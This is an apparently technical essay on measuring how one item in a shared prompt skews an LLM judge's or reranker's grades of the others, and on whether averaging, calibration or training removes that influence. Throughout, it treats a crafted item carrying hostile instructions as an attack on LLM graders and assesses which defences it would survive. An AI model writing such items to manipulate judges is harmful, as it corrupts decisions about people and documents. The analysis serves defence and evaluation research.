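Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because vaccinating one person can protect others. In 2008, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined separate effects for the person who receives a treatment and for the others in the same group. They assumed that people can affect one another within a group but not across groups. When a language model ranks or grades candidates, the group is the set of candidates that share a prompt.

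Call the item in the test slot E, and write Yᵢ(v) for the grade of item i when the test slot contains v. Then

- direct effect = Y_E(crafted) − Y_E(twin)
- spillover effect on item i = Yᵢ(crafted) − Yᵢ(twin), for every untouched item i.

Hudgens and Halloran's general definitions also average over the different ways of treating the rest of the group, which is unnecessary here because only one item is ever crafted. "Direct" refers to whose grade changes, so if the crafted text lowers an earlier verdict and that verdict then affects E's grade, the change in E's grade is still part of the direct effect.

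The average spillover can be zero even when the crafted item badly skews its neighbours' results, because some neighbours may gain what others lose. A study should therefore report both the average shift and the typical size of a shift, regardless of direction.

Three outcomes can reveal spillover: the untouched items' scores, their order relative to one another, and whether each one meets a fixed cut-off score, such as 6 points. Rank in the full list cannot isolate spillover, because an untouched item's rank also changes when the altered item moves past it (displacement). A rule that keeps the best three items has the same problem.

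The probability of being chosen is also an unsuitable measure. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes an online marketplace in which making one listing more attractive lowers the booking probability of every other listing shown with it. This drop is equivalent to displacement, so the odds of one unchanged listing being chosen over another are a better measure.

### How much would change anyway?

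Some verdicts would change even if the researcher sent the same prompt twice. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time, does not prevent this on hosted models. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. Rerunning the comparisons unchanged moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the questions.

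Noise differs greatly between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that identical reruns changed 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku and 5 to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about 40% changing on close calls. Noise also depends on the prompt. Yorke found rates of 18 to 21% when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict and 2 to 7% when it gave only the verdict. A noise estimate from another study is therefore of little use, and the crafted prompt and the twin prompt each need their own reruns.

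Yorke subtracts the average of the two rerun rates from the rate of change between two set-ups. Applied to a crafted item, with F for the flip rate between two runs, this gives

excess = F(crafted, twin) − ½ · [F(crafted, crafted) + F(twin, twin)].

When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes under the default and 19.3% under the new instructions, so the difference between instructions was only 6.7 points above the average rerun rate.

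For yes-or-no decisions, suppose an item passes with probability p beside the crafted item and q beside the twin. If the runs are independent, the three flip rates are p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), and the excess is (p − q)². A large change in an item's chances can therefore produce only a small excess. For example, an item whose chance of passing falls from 80% to 50% adds nine percentage points to the excess.

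For numerical scores, the researcher can use the squared measure that Rajput and colleagues applied to log-odds. On simulated data with no real effect, their measure averaged zero. It seems more natural to subtract the size of the rerun difference from the size of the shift, but this gave too high an answer.

If a model always returns the same output for the same prompt, rerunning it gives no new information, so the researcher needs to rename the items' keys instead. Li and colleagues found that two models ranked candidates slightly better, and a third ranked them worse, when the candidates' labels were changed. Because new labels alone can alter a ranking, the crafted item should change more decisions than renaming the keys in the twin prompt does.

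If the model gives its verdict without reasoning first, the probability it assigns to each possible verdict is a more sensitive measure than the verdict itself. At temperature zero, a yes-or-no verdict stays the same when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but changes when it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. To reduce noise, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using these probabilities instead of lowering the temperature.

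The result also depends on which untouched items are chosen. If all of them are far from the cut-off, even a harmful item may change no decisions. Yorke's reruns changed 43% of outcomes on questions where the judge had shown no preference, but only about 5% where its preference was strong. Yorke measured the strength of preference in a separate run. Otherwise, an outcome that looked close by chance in one run could have counted as both a close call and a change.

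### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model grades four product reviews, A to D, from 0 to 10 and keeps those that score at least 6. The test slot, E, is third in the list.

| Content of the test slot | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | – |
| Ordinary review | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Twin | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
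| Crafted review | 7.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The direct effect is 9.2 − 5.5, or 3.7 points. The spillover effects on A to D are −0.6, −1.2, −0.2 and −0.4, which average −0.6. Comparing the crafted review with the empty slot would have given an average of −0.7, but the harmless twin also produces 0.1 of that fall. Replacing the twin with the ordinary review moves the other scores by 0.1 on average, in no consistent direction.

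Suppose every score changes by 0.2 when the same prompt runs again. The average squared spillover is (0.36 + 1.44 + 0.04 + 0.16)/4, or 0.50. Subtracting the squared noise, 0.2² = 0.04, leaves 0.46, and the square root gives a typical shift of 0.68 points. C's fall of 0.2 is no larger than the change between reruns, so it is not evidence of spillover.

The researcher can separate displacement from spillover in the ranks by combining E's score from the crafted prompt with the other items' scores from the twin prompt. This gives the ranking that would result if only E's score had changed.

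| Review | Rank with twin | Rank if only E's score changes | Rank with crafted review | Displacement | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 down | None |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 down | 1 down |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 down | 1 up |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | None | None |

E pushed C down one place, but C regained that place because B lost so many points. C is therefore third both times, and its rank in the full list doesn't show either change. Among A to D alone, one of the six pairs changed order, and one of the four decisions changed because B fell below 6 points.

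### Why the prompt is the unit for error bars

The result from a single set of prompts like this one could be due to chance, so the researcher needs many sets with different neighbours. Forty sets give 160 measurements of spillover onto untouched items, but these are not independent. The four neighbours in each set share a prompt with the same crafted review, and whatever makes the model react strongly in that prompt probably affects several of them.

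Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that error bars should allow for clusters if the researcher sampled whole groups or treated whole groups together. Both apply here, since the neighbours enter the experiment as a set and all appear beside the same crafted item.

For each set of neighbours, the researcher subtracts the twin scores from the crafted scores and averages the differences across all reruns and rotations, which gives one number per set. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of the number of sets.

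To continue the invented example, suppose the spillover effects have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and two effects from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. Treating all 160 effects as independent gives a standard error of 1.2/√160, or 0.09. The correct standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of untouched items per prompt and ρ is the correlation. For four items the factor is 1.7, so the standard error is 0.16, and an average spillover of −0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to −0.3. With 24 untouched items per prompt, the factor would be 3.8.

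Factors of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without it. When Xie and Alanwar allowed for shared prompts in their estimates of the membership effect, the correction was much smaller, multiplying the standard deviation by 0.90 to 1.19. But their batches contained only ordinary items. An instruction to lower all the other grades would probably make the changes within a prompt much more alike.

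A claim about hostile instructions in general requires testing many different instructions. If all 40 sets of neighbours contain the same hostile sentence, the error bars apply only to that sentence, and adding more sets does not help to generalise to other crafted texts.

The design is affordable for short items. Five positions, four contents and two runs make 40 calls per set. Renaming the keys in the crafted and twin prompts adds ten, for a total of 50 calls per set, or 2,000 calls for 40 sets. Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for nearly 300,000 calls to Jev, though many models cost far more per call.

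The calls should run in random order, in case the service changes during the experiment. Rajput and colleagues ran out of credit about three-quarters of the way through their run, which stopped for six hours. They had shuffled the calls, so the pause affected all conditions alike.

### What other designs can identify

Researchers have used several other designs to study how items influence one another.

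| Design | What changes | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The order of a fixed set of items | How much the results depend on order and slot together | The effect of an item's presence |
| Re-partition | Which items share a prompt, along with order and slot | How often decisions depend on the batch, and membership's share if other conditions hold slot or membership fixed | Which neighbour caused a change |
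| Fixed-target | A whole group of neighbours, while the targets keep their slots | Whether strong or weak neighbours raise or lower the targets' scores | The effect of one neighbour |
| Add-or-remove | Whether one extra item is in the list | Whether its presence changes the scores or odds of the others | Whether its content or the longer list is responsible, unless another added item serves as a control |
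| Copy | Whether the list contains an item twice, or nearly so | Whether the model treats the two versions as substitutes | The effect of crafted text that resembles no other item |
| Single-slot replacement | The content of one slot | Whether this item's content changes the verdicts on the others | The effect of several crafted items together |

A permutation test can miss the effect of a crafted item entirely. If the item lowers every other score by one point regardless of its position, shuffling the list won't change the scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises a related objection to a test for spillover between people whose cases come before the same judge. Spillover can occur because the judge may respond differently to algorithmic predictions after seeing them in earlier cases. An earlier study used a permutation test and found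 no significant spillover, but the test kept the share of cases with a prediction constant, so it could not effectively detect this kind of influence.

Re-partitioning changes which documents share a prompt, but averaging over the batches dilutes the effect of any single neighbour. Suppose 100 documents are split at random into batches of 20, and one crafted document lowers its neighbours' chance of being judged relevant by 30 percentage points. Each other document shares a batch with the crafted one 19 times in 99, so its contextual relevance, the average over all batches that Huang and colleagues estimate, falls by only about six points.

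Their estimate also treats the judgements on different documents as independent. They note that this is unsuitable when understanding one document requires evidence from another.

Putting the crafted document into every test prompt is more efficient than comparing batches that contain it with batches that do not. Only one batch in each partition contains the document, so that comparison would take many partitions.

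*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) combines several of these designs in a related setting, where a judge checks one response against many criteria in the same prompt. The researchers compare the verdict on each criterion when it is judged alone and within the full set, and also when it is in a small set and a larger one. They also reorder the criteria and add some from unrelated conversations.

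When Qwen3-32B graded medical conversations, it gave the same verdict for 89% of the criteria whether it saw each one alone or with the full set, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Reruns agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise explains little of the difference. None of the four tests replaces one criterion while keeping the number and positions of the others the same, so they show that the set matters but not which criterion is responsible.

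### Fixed pools of eight documents

Holding the set of items fixed does not by itself test whether one item skews the rest. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) compares rerankers on the same documents to rule out differences in what a search engine retrieved. It uses 345 pools of eight news articles, each pool chosen by an editor for one topic, and takes the first sentence of the editor's summary as the query. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini each ranked all eight articles in one prompt, with the articles in the same shuffled order for all three models.

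Arat and Sefer compared the models' rankings with those from two simple methods. BM25 ranks articles by the words they share with the query. MMR starts from BM25's scores but marks an article down if it resembles one already selected. Agreement with BM25, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.19 for Llama, 0.33 for Qwen and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. The articles in Llama's top five overlapped with one another in wording slightly less than those in BM25's top five, and the articles in GPT-5-mini's overlapped slightly more.

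All the rankers had the same articles, so retrieval cannot explain these differences. Order may still explain part of them, because models given the same order can favor different positions in it. GPT-5-mini also ran at its default temperature, so some of its choices may be random.

The diagnostic never replaces an article, so it cannot measure spillover. Llama's selections may be more varied because it marks down an article for resembling another, as MMR does, or because it judges each article separately and happens to prefer ones that are less alike. Replacing one of the eight articles with a near-copy of another would help distinguish these explanations. If Llama marks down repetition, at least one of the two similar articles should fall relative to the other six more often than when an ordinary article takes the same slot.

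## Do averaging, calibration and training remove the influence?

Developers who keep several items in one prompt can try to limit the influence by running the prompt in several orders and combining the results, estimating the model's bias toward certain positions and subtracting it, or training the model to depend less on order.

### Averaging over orders

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed *permutation self-consistency* for listwise ranking. A program has the model rank the list repeatedly (20 times in their tests), shuffling it each time. It then looks for the *central ranking*, the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the model's rankings. Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. The central ranking is A-B-C, because it disagrees with each of the other two on only one pair, for a total of two. Every other ranking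 has a total of at least three. If the list is too long for one prompt, the program applies the procedure to each sliding window.

Weak models gained the most on three sorting tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order. Agreement with the correct order rose by an average of 157% for LLaMA2-7B but only 2 to 7% for GPT-4. On passage reranking, nDCG@10 rose by an average of 5% for GPT-4, 2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.4% for RankVicuna, whose training already included shuffled lists. Five rankings gave about two-thirds of the improvement that twenty did.

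Tang and colleagues also prove that the central ranking converges to the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that shuffling makes the model's errors random, which is plausible for errors caused by an item's position. But if the model ranks B above A in every order because of something in B's text, the central ranking will repeat the mistake however many shuffles it combines. It will also retain any influence from neighbours that persists across orders.

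The method also works with scores. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro grade passages from 0 to 3, and averaged up to 15 grades per passage. On a collection of legal documents, averaging raised GPT-4o's nDCG@10 from 0.438 to 0.513 when it graded passages in batches, but only from 0.449 to 0.468 when it graded them one at a time.

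Repeating an identical prompt helped less than changing the batch. With batches of ten legal passages, repeating every prompt unchanged raised Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy (area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100) from 22 to 27, while drawing new batches each time raised it to 38.

Korikov and colleagues also compared drawing new batches with shuffling the passages inside fixed ones. New batches gave higher accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower in one, but the average gain was only about one point. This fits the earlier finding that which passages share a batch matters less than their order, though accuracy is a weak measure of how stable individual decisions are.

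### What voting leaves

Shuffling a fixed batch averages over order and slot, but not over which answers are in the batch. In an earlier example, a student's answer was graded CORRECT in 80% of the arrangements of batch A and 40% of the arrangements of batch B. If the model grades each batch once, the two grades differ 56% of the time. A majority vote over nine arrangements passes the answer 98% of the time in batch A and 27% of the time in batch B, so the decisions differ 72% of the time. With enough votes, the answer would almost always pass in A and fail in B.

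Most items lean the same way in both batches, so voting does reduce flips overall. To see by how much, let V_N be the variance in an item's score that comes from membership, and V_R the variance that comes from rearranging a batch. The average over m arrangements has the variance

V_N + V_R/m.

Averaging over more arrangements reduces the variance due to arrangement, but not the variance due to which candidates are in the batch. Xie and Alanwar estimate that batch membership contributes about 17% of the variance between random batches, so averaging over nine arrangements leaves 0.17 + 0.83/9, or 26%, of that variance. Because the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the variance, about half of them should remain.

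Majority voting over several arrangements reduces the influence but doesn't remove it. When five models graded harmful comments and student answers, 71 to 76% of the flips between two random partitions remained with three arrangements, 60 to 69% with five, and 52 to 60% with nine. Using nine arrangements also takes nine times as much computation as using one.

Membership is only part of the reason so many flips remain. Under the threshold model, a vote over nine arrangements would leave 42 to 45% of the flips even if membership had no effect. A vote ignores how far each score is from the cut-off, whereas an average uses that information. But averaging the models' probabilities over nine orders still left 49 to 60% of the flips, because the effect of membership remained. Even with unlimited arrangements, the threshold model predicts that 4.5 to 8.9% of items would get different decisions in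 two batches.

Voting over newly drawn batches also averages over which other items are in the batch. As batches are added, the vote converges on the decision the item gets in most batches, which may not be the one it gets alone. Suppose an answer fails when the model grades it alone but passes in 70% of random batches. The decision from one batch then differs from the decision made alone 70% of the time, and the majority decision from fifteen batches differs 95% of the time.

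Xie and Alanwar found that decisions from one random batch differed from single-item grading in 10.9 to 19.8% of cases, and majority decisions across fifteen batches differed in 8.4 to 17.8%. On average, using fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Part of the rest arose because batch grading was stricter or more lenient overall, and adjusting the cut-off to correct for this lowered the disagreement to 7.9 to 13.5%.

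Where the majority vote across fifteen batches differed from single-item grading, the vote matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. A developer who needs single-item decisions cannot recover them by voting, but those decisions are not always better.

### Choosing which batches to sample

Huang and colleagues designed TS-SetRank to estimate a document's contextual relevance, which is its average chance of being judged relevant across all the batches in which it might appear. The method makes a fixed number of model calls on different batches of ten documents and records how often the model judges each document relevant.

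For each document, the program keeps two counts, α and β, both starting at 1. A "relevant" verdict adds 1 to α and a "not relevant" verdict adds 1 to β. The counts define a *Beta distribution*, which describes how likely each possible value of the document's contextual relevance is, given the verdicts so far. The program ranks documents by the mean of this distribution, α/(α + β). After three "relevant" verdicts and one "not relevant", α is 4, β is 2 and the mean is 0.67. After thirty and ten, the mean is 0.74 and the distribution is much narrower.

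The program first picks batches at random. It then switches to *Thompson sampling*, in which it draws one random value from each document's distribution and puts the ten documents with the highest values in the next batch. Documents with good records appear often, but a document with few verdicts can still be picked because its distribution is wide.

The table shows nDCG@10 for 100 candidates per query on BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning, and on nine collections from BEIR, a more general set.

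| Method | BRIGHT | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Setwise ranking with heap sort, about 110 calls | 0.256 | 0.408 |
| 100 random batches | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| 75 random batches, then 25 by Thompson sampling | 0.294 | 0.429 |

Random batches account for most of the improvement over the retriever. Thompson sampling helps more when few calls are available. After 50 calls on BEIR, using it from the start scored 0.417, compared with 0.393 for random batches. However, its batches must run one after another, while random batches can all run at once.

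The comparison with heap sort also reflects how much text the model read. TS-SetRank used batches of ten documents and heap sort compared three at a time, so the model read about three times as many documents with TS-SetRank. TS-SetRank did worse than the retriever's original order on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, where that order scored 0.441 and every version of TS-SetRank scored below 0.30.

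Thompson sampling also changes what the program estimates, because later batches consist mostly of documents that have often been judged relevant. If strong neighbours lower a document's chance of being judged relevant, the leading candidates will be judged relevant less often than they would be in random batches. Huang and colleagues report ranking quality, which does not show whether this happens.

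### Subtracting the preference for a slot

Calibration tries to measure the bias directly, which takes far fewer calls. In *CapCal*, the method that Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, propose, the program sends the model a second prompt in which a placeholder replaces the text of every passage. The query and the passage numbers stay. With no text to compare, a model without a slot preference should give every number the same probability, so the program treats any difference as bias. When C passages remain to be ranked, the corrected score of passage i is

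S(i) = P(i | real prompt) − α · (P(i | placeholder prompt) − 1/C).

The factor α is larger when the model is less certain, because an uncertain model is more likely to rely on position. Suppose four passages remain and α is 1. With real text, the model gives passage 1 a probability of 0.38 and passage 3 a probability of 0.34. With placeholders, it gives them 0.40 and 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23 for passage 1 and 0.34 + 0.05 = 0.39 for passage 3, so passage 3 comes first.

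The correction helped a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose average nDCG@10 rose from 0.499 to 0.549 on web search and from 0.297 to 0.356 on five specialised collections. The correction scored higher than permutation self-consistency with ten shuffles on nine of ten collections. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average on web search barely changed, from 0.660 to 0.662, and scores fell on two of the five specialised collections.

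Lv and colleagues' results on DL23, a web search collection, do not support their conclusion that the choice of placeholder matters little. Their default, the sentence "This is a placeholder", raised Qwen3-0.6B's score there from 0.546 to 0.576. Six of the seven alternatives they tried lowered it, in one case to 0.493.

When Frohmann and colleagues applied the same calibration to Qwen3-4B as a batch scorer, it had almost no effect. nDCG@10 went from 0.370 to 0.372, instability (τ-PSI) from 0.298 to 0.293, and the overlap between retained sets from 0.439 to 0.427. This may be because a document's slot and which of the five prompts it was in together explained less than a fifth of the variation in its score between orders. Much of the rest probably came from the neighbours' texts, which are absent from the placeholder prompts used for calibration.

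A related correction keeps the documents and removes the query. It is used in *attention-based reranking*, where a program ranks documents by the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the query's tokens draw on each document, instead of asking the model for a ranking. The program replaces the query with "N/A", reads the weights again and subtracts them from the original weights. Because the real documents stay in the prompt, this could in principle also remove some influence between neighbouring documents, as long as that influence does not depend on the query.

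*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on three models and two collections. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two document orders rose from 0.18–0.29 to 0.30–0.49, and nDCG improved for every model on both collections. Even in the best case, 26% of document pairs still changed places, down from 36%, so considerable order dependence remained.

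Calibration can also remove evidence of relevance. In InstructIR, a test set in which each query comes with a long description of the user, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.677 without calibration and 0.228 with it. The "N/A" prompt still contained the description, which by itself indicated which documents were relevant, so calibration subtracted much of that evidence. When Karypis and colleagues left the description out of the "N/A" prompt, the score rose to 0.810. On tasks where every query had the same short instruction, leaving it out usually made the results worse.

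### Training against slot preferences

The methods so far don't change the model. Qiao and colleagues instead trained DebiasFirst to counter two causes they propose for a preference for early passages. One is the model's architecture, which gives early tokens extra attention and tends to weaken attention over long distances. The other is that relevant passages are concentrated near the top of the training lists.

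They counter the imbalance in the data by shuffling each training list, dividing it into groups and rotating the groups, so that every passage appears in many parts of the list. For the model's own tendency to favor certain positions, they use *inverse-propensity weighting*. They had an existing reranker called First sort 3,000 lists in ten random orders each, and counted how often it moved a passage from each input slot to each output rank. These frequencies are the propensities. During training, they divide the penalty for putting two passages in the wrong order by the propensities of both passages' moves. If First moves passages to first place four times as often from slot 1 as from slot 20, a training example with the rarer move counts four times as much, other things being equal.

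With shuffled input, the average nDCG@10 over ten collections was 0.403 without shuffling the training data and 0.498 with ordinary random shuffling. Rotating the groups raised it to 0.519, weighting alone also gave 0.519, and both together gave 0.520. Either technique therefore seems enough for average quality, although results varied least with both when the relevant passage moved through the list.

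On one web search collection, DebiasFirst with a single candidate order outperformed First with permutation self-consistency for all 20 orders tested. On another, it did so for 17 of 20. Averaging still improved DebiasFirst a little.

When Frohmann and colleagues adapted this training to scores, the results were no more stable than with training on shuffled copies alone. The weights correct for the average effect of each slot, so they cannot target an effect that depends on which texts are next to each other.

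### Penalising disagreement between orders

Frohmann and colleagues developed *order-consistency fine-tuning*, which penalises the model for scoring the same document differently in different orders. A teacher, by default the same model before training, first grades each document once. During training, the model scores the same 20 documents in N random orders. Let sᵢ(d) be the score of document d in order i, s̄(d) its average over the N orders and y(d) the teacher's grade. The loss is

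mean over d of (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ [mean over d of (sᵢ(d) − s̄(d))²].

The first term keeps the scores close to the teacher's grades and uses only one of the orders. The second is the variance of each document's score across orders. Without the first term, the model could minimize the loss by giving every document the same score. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training on the teacher's grades.

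For passage reranking, N was 2 and λ was 5. Suppose the teacher's grade for a document is 2.0 and the model scores it 1.8 in one order and 1.2 in the other. The first term is (1.8 − 2.0)² = 0.04. Both scores are 0.3 from their average of 1.5, so the variance is 0.09 and the second term is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. For this document, the disagreement between orders adds over ten times as much to the loss as the distance from the teacher's grade.

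Training with the penalty produced the steadiest of the five trained scorers compared earlier. Compared with ordinary training on the same grades, it lowered instability on search from 0.209 to 0.083 and raised the overlap between retained sets from 0.656 to 0.835. On questions that required several documents, the share of answers that changed between two orders fell from 17.7% to 12.5%. The selection of best and worst chatbot responses still changed 66% of the time, down from 87%.

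Once trained, the model needs to see the candidates in only one order. Its retained sets had an overlap of 0.835, compared with 0.707 for the untrained model after averaging over ten orders. This training makes each call less sensitive to order, whereas averaging only smooths the final score. Averaging the trained model's scores made them steadier still.

Like voting within a batch, the penalty addresses only the effect of order, because the training orders shuffle the same 20 documents. A document's score is its average over all orders of the prompt plus a deviation for the current order. The penalty shrinks the deviation but doesn't limit how much the average depends on the other 19 documents.

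Frohmann and colleagues also tested a change that was not part of training. They removed one random document from the 100 candidates, added the retriever's next candidate at the end of the list, and compared how the model ranked the 99 documents that appeared in both lists. With ordinary training, 9.9% of the pairs changed order, while with the penalty 3.1% did. Training on different orders therefore also made the rankings more stable when one candidate was replaced.

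It is unclear how much of this improvement concerns membership. Removing a document moves every later one up a slot and shifts one document across each later boundary between the prompts of 20. The test therefore combines the effect of different neighbours with the effect of small slot changes, which the model had been trained to withstand. Putting the new document in the removed document's place would have separated the two effects.

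### Would these methods stop a crafted item?

All of these experiments used ordinary items, and Frohmann and colleagues state that their random shuffles do not represent a worst case. The results therefore do not show whether any of the methods protects the other items from one crafted to influence their ranks or grades, though how each method works suggests where it would fail.

Shuffling prevents an attacker from choosing a position in the prompt, which matters because Yue and Yao's hostile questions usually did the most harm in the first position. But a majority vote amplifies whatever happens in most orders. Crafted text that makes a neighbour fail in 40% of orders would make it fail a nine-order vote 27% of the time, while text that makes it fail in 60% of orders would make it fail the vote 73% of the time. An instruction that works in nearly every order would survive the vote almost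 every time.

Drawing new batches dilutes a crafted item's effect because most batches do not contain it, but Thompson sampling could undo much of this protection. If the crafted text also gets its own document judged relevant, the program will keep choosing that document for later batches, where it will appear alongside the strongest competing candidates.

CapCal's placeholders replace the crafted text along with everything else, so its correction does not account for that text's effect. Order-consistency training does not correct for a crafted item that lowers a neighbour's score equally in every order. A developer could change the training to compare two versions of a prompt that differ only in one neighbour's text, for example a crafted item and a harmless version of it, and penalise any change in the other items' scores.

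## Are items better judged together or apart?

Judging items in a shared prompt costs less than judging them in separate ones, and it lets the model compare them. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed BatchEval, in which a model scores several texts in one prompt, using the others as points of comparison. The benefit may depend on averaging. In Korikov and colleagues' tests on legal documents, GPT-4o ranked documents better when it graded them in batches than one at a time, but only when the program averaged several grades per document.

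When each item is judged in its own prompt, its verdict doesn't depend on which other items happen to be in the batch, and an item written to manipulate the model can't affect the verdicts on the others. Advocates of joint and separate judging are mostly measuring different things, so they often seem to disagree about whether batches are safe.

### Accurate totals and stable decisions

Pipal and colleagues make the best-supported case for large batches. They had eight commercial models code 3,962 tweets that people had already labelled. For six of the models, going from one tweet per prompt to 100 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and cut token costs by over 80%. They conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models, and that the choice of model affects accuracy more than batch size does. But with 250 or more tweets per prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano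 lost 27 to 36 points and often returned output that the program could not read.

Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and ran each condition once, so no tweet appeared in two different batches of the same size. The study therefore can't show how many labels depended on the batch.

They also argue that batching adds less error than human coders' disagreement, which ranged from 6 to 21%. But disagreement counts every tweet on which two coders differ, while accuracy can stay the same when some labels become wrong and others become right. Comparing disagreement with the flip rate, which counts every changed label, would be fairer. On harder tasks, Xie and Alanwar measured flip rates of 11 to 22% between random batches, about as high as the coders' disagreement.

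The right measure depends on how people use the labels. A social scientist estimating the share of tweets about a topic can accept flips that cancel out, but a student whose answer drops from CORRECT to PARTIAL isn't helped when another student's grade rises by chance. Totals also need checking, because batching can shift labels in one direction, as it did when Gemma-4 flagged far fewer comments in batches.

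Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. The verdicts are then independent of one another, but they can still be wrong, and an item written to manipulate the model can still raise its own grade.

### When neighbours improve the judgement

Frohmann and colleagues measured how much a shared prompt helps. They define the *width effect* as the difference between a candidate's score in a shared prompt, averaged over orders, and its score alone. They also report the corresponding difference in ranking quality, shown below. Qwen3-4B, after training with the penalty for disagreement between orders, did both kinds of scoring. For chatbot responses, they measured ranking quality with nDCG@1, which depends only on the top-ranked response.

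| Task | Items per prompt | Gain with one order | Gain averaged over ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage relevance (18 collections) | 20 | 0.000 | +0.020 |
| Questions that need several documents (3 collections) | 10 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Responses: PPE-MATH | 4 | +0.096 | +0.132 |
| Responses: PPE MMLU-Pro | 4 | +0.074 | +0.076 |
| Responses: RewardBench-2 | 4 | +0.020 | +0.036 |
| Responses: Nectar | 4 | +0.006 | +0.026 |
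| Responses: RM-Bench | 4 | −0.040 | −0.033 |

The gain on multi-document questions fits the sea otter example, where one passage supplied the fact that made another relevant.

Frohmann and colleagues checked that the gain came from the neighbours' content by replacing the nine real neighbours with unrelated passages of the same length. They also scored each passage alone, but with a ten-slot answer form. The real content accounted for a gain of 0.048, the longer prompt and the passage's position for a gain of 0.003, and the longer answer form for a loss of 0.008.

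The final answers also improved when the scorer saw the passages together. A second model answered each question from the scorer's top five passages. On HotpotQA, one of the three collections, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones (F1) was 0.743, compared with 0.684 for a scorer trained and used on single passages. On the other two, it was 0.531 compared with 0.459, and 0.546 compared with 0.532.

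On passage relevance, neighbours helped much less. Averaged over ten orders, the gain was 0.020, but more than half of it came from ArguAna, a collection of arguments where most of the gain came from the longer answer form. Without ArguAna, the gain was 0.009, nearly all of it from the neighbours' content. With a single order, this gain disappeared, probably because order effects cancelled it. A version of the model trained to score passages one at a time had an nDCG@10 of 0.466, about the same as the batch scorer's 0.459.

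The results for chatbot responses don't support a general rule. When Frohmann and colleagues compared batch and single-item scorers built on a Gemma model, the batch scorer again did better on PPE-MATH, by 0.109, and worse on RM-Bench, by 0.065. On PPE MMLU-Pro, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

These gains also depend on training. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.062 lower when it ranked passages in batches than when it judged each one alone. Much of this loss probably came from how the program formed the batches, since assigning candidates to the prompts in turn recovered nearly as much.

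A developer can also use shared prompts only to produce training labels. A single-passage scorer's ranking score was 0.029 higher when the teacher that graded its training data saw 20 passages at once instead of one. This approach was less reliable on questions that need several documents. A single-passage scorer trained on shared-prompt labels recovered most of the improvement in F1 on HotpotQA and less than half on MuSiQue, and it did worse than ordinary single-passage training on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

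Sharing a prompt also saves time. Scoring 100 passages took 2.24 seconds with one passage per prompt and 1.24 seconds with 20, on one graphics processor handling one query at a time.

### Finer scores for single items

Some of the apparent advantage of judging items together may come from the coarse scales used for single items. If the model can answer only "relevant" or "not relevant", many documents tie, whereas a listwise ranking has to separate them. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) improved single-item ranking by offering the model several levels of relevance.

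In 2025, most researchers still thought listwise ranking worked better than scoring items one at a time. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, found that its lead shrank when the single-item scale had enough levels, and was no longer statistically significant for many combinations of model and dataset. This weakens the argument that models can judge relevance well only by comparison, though it does not prove that the two methods are equally good.

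A program can also get finer scores from the same scale by averaging the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives document A a 10% chance of grade 1, 60% of grade 2 and 30% of grade 3, and document B a 40% chance of grade 1 and 60% of grade 2. The most probable grade is 2 for both, but their average grades are 2.2 and 1.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average consistently worked better than the most probable grade, whether the judge saw one item, two or a list.

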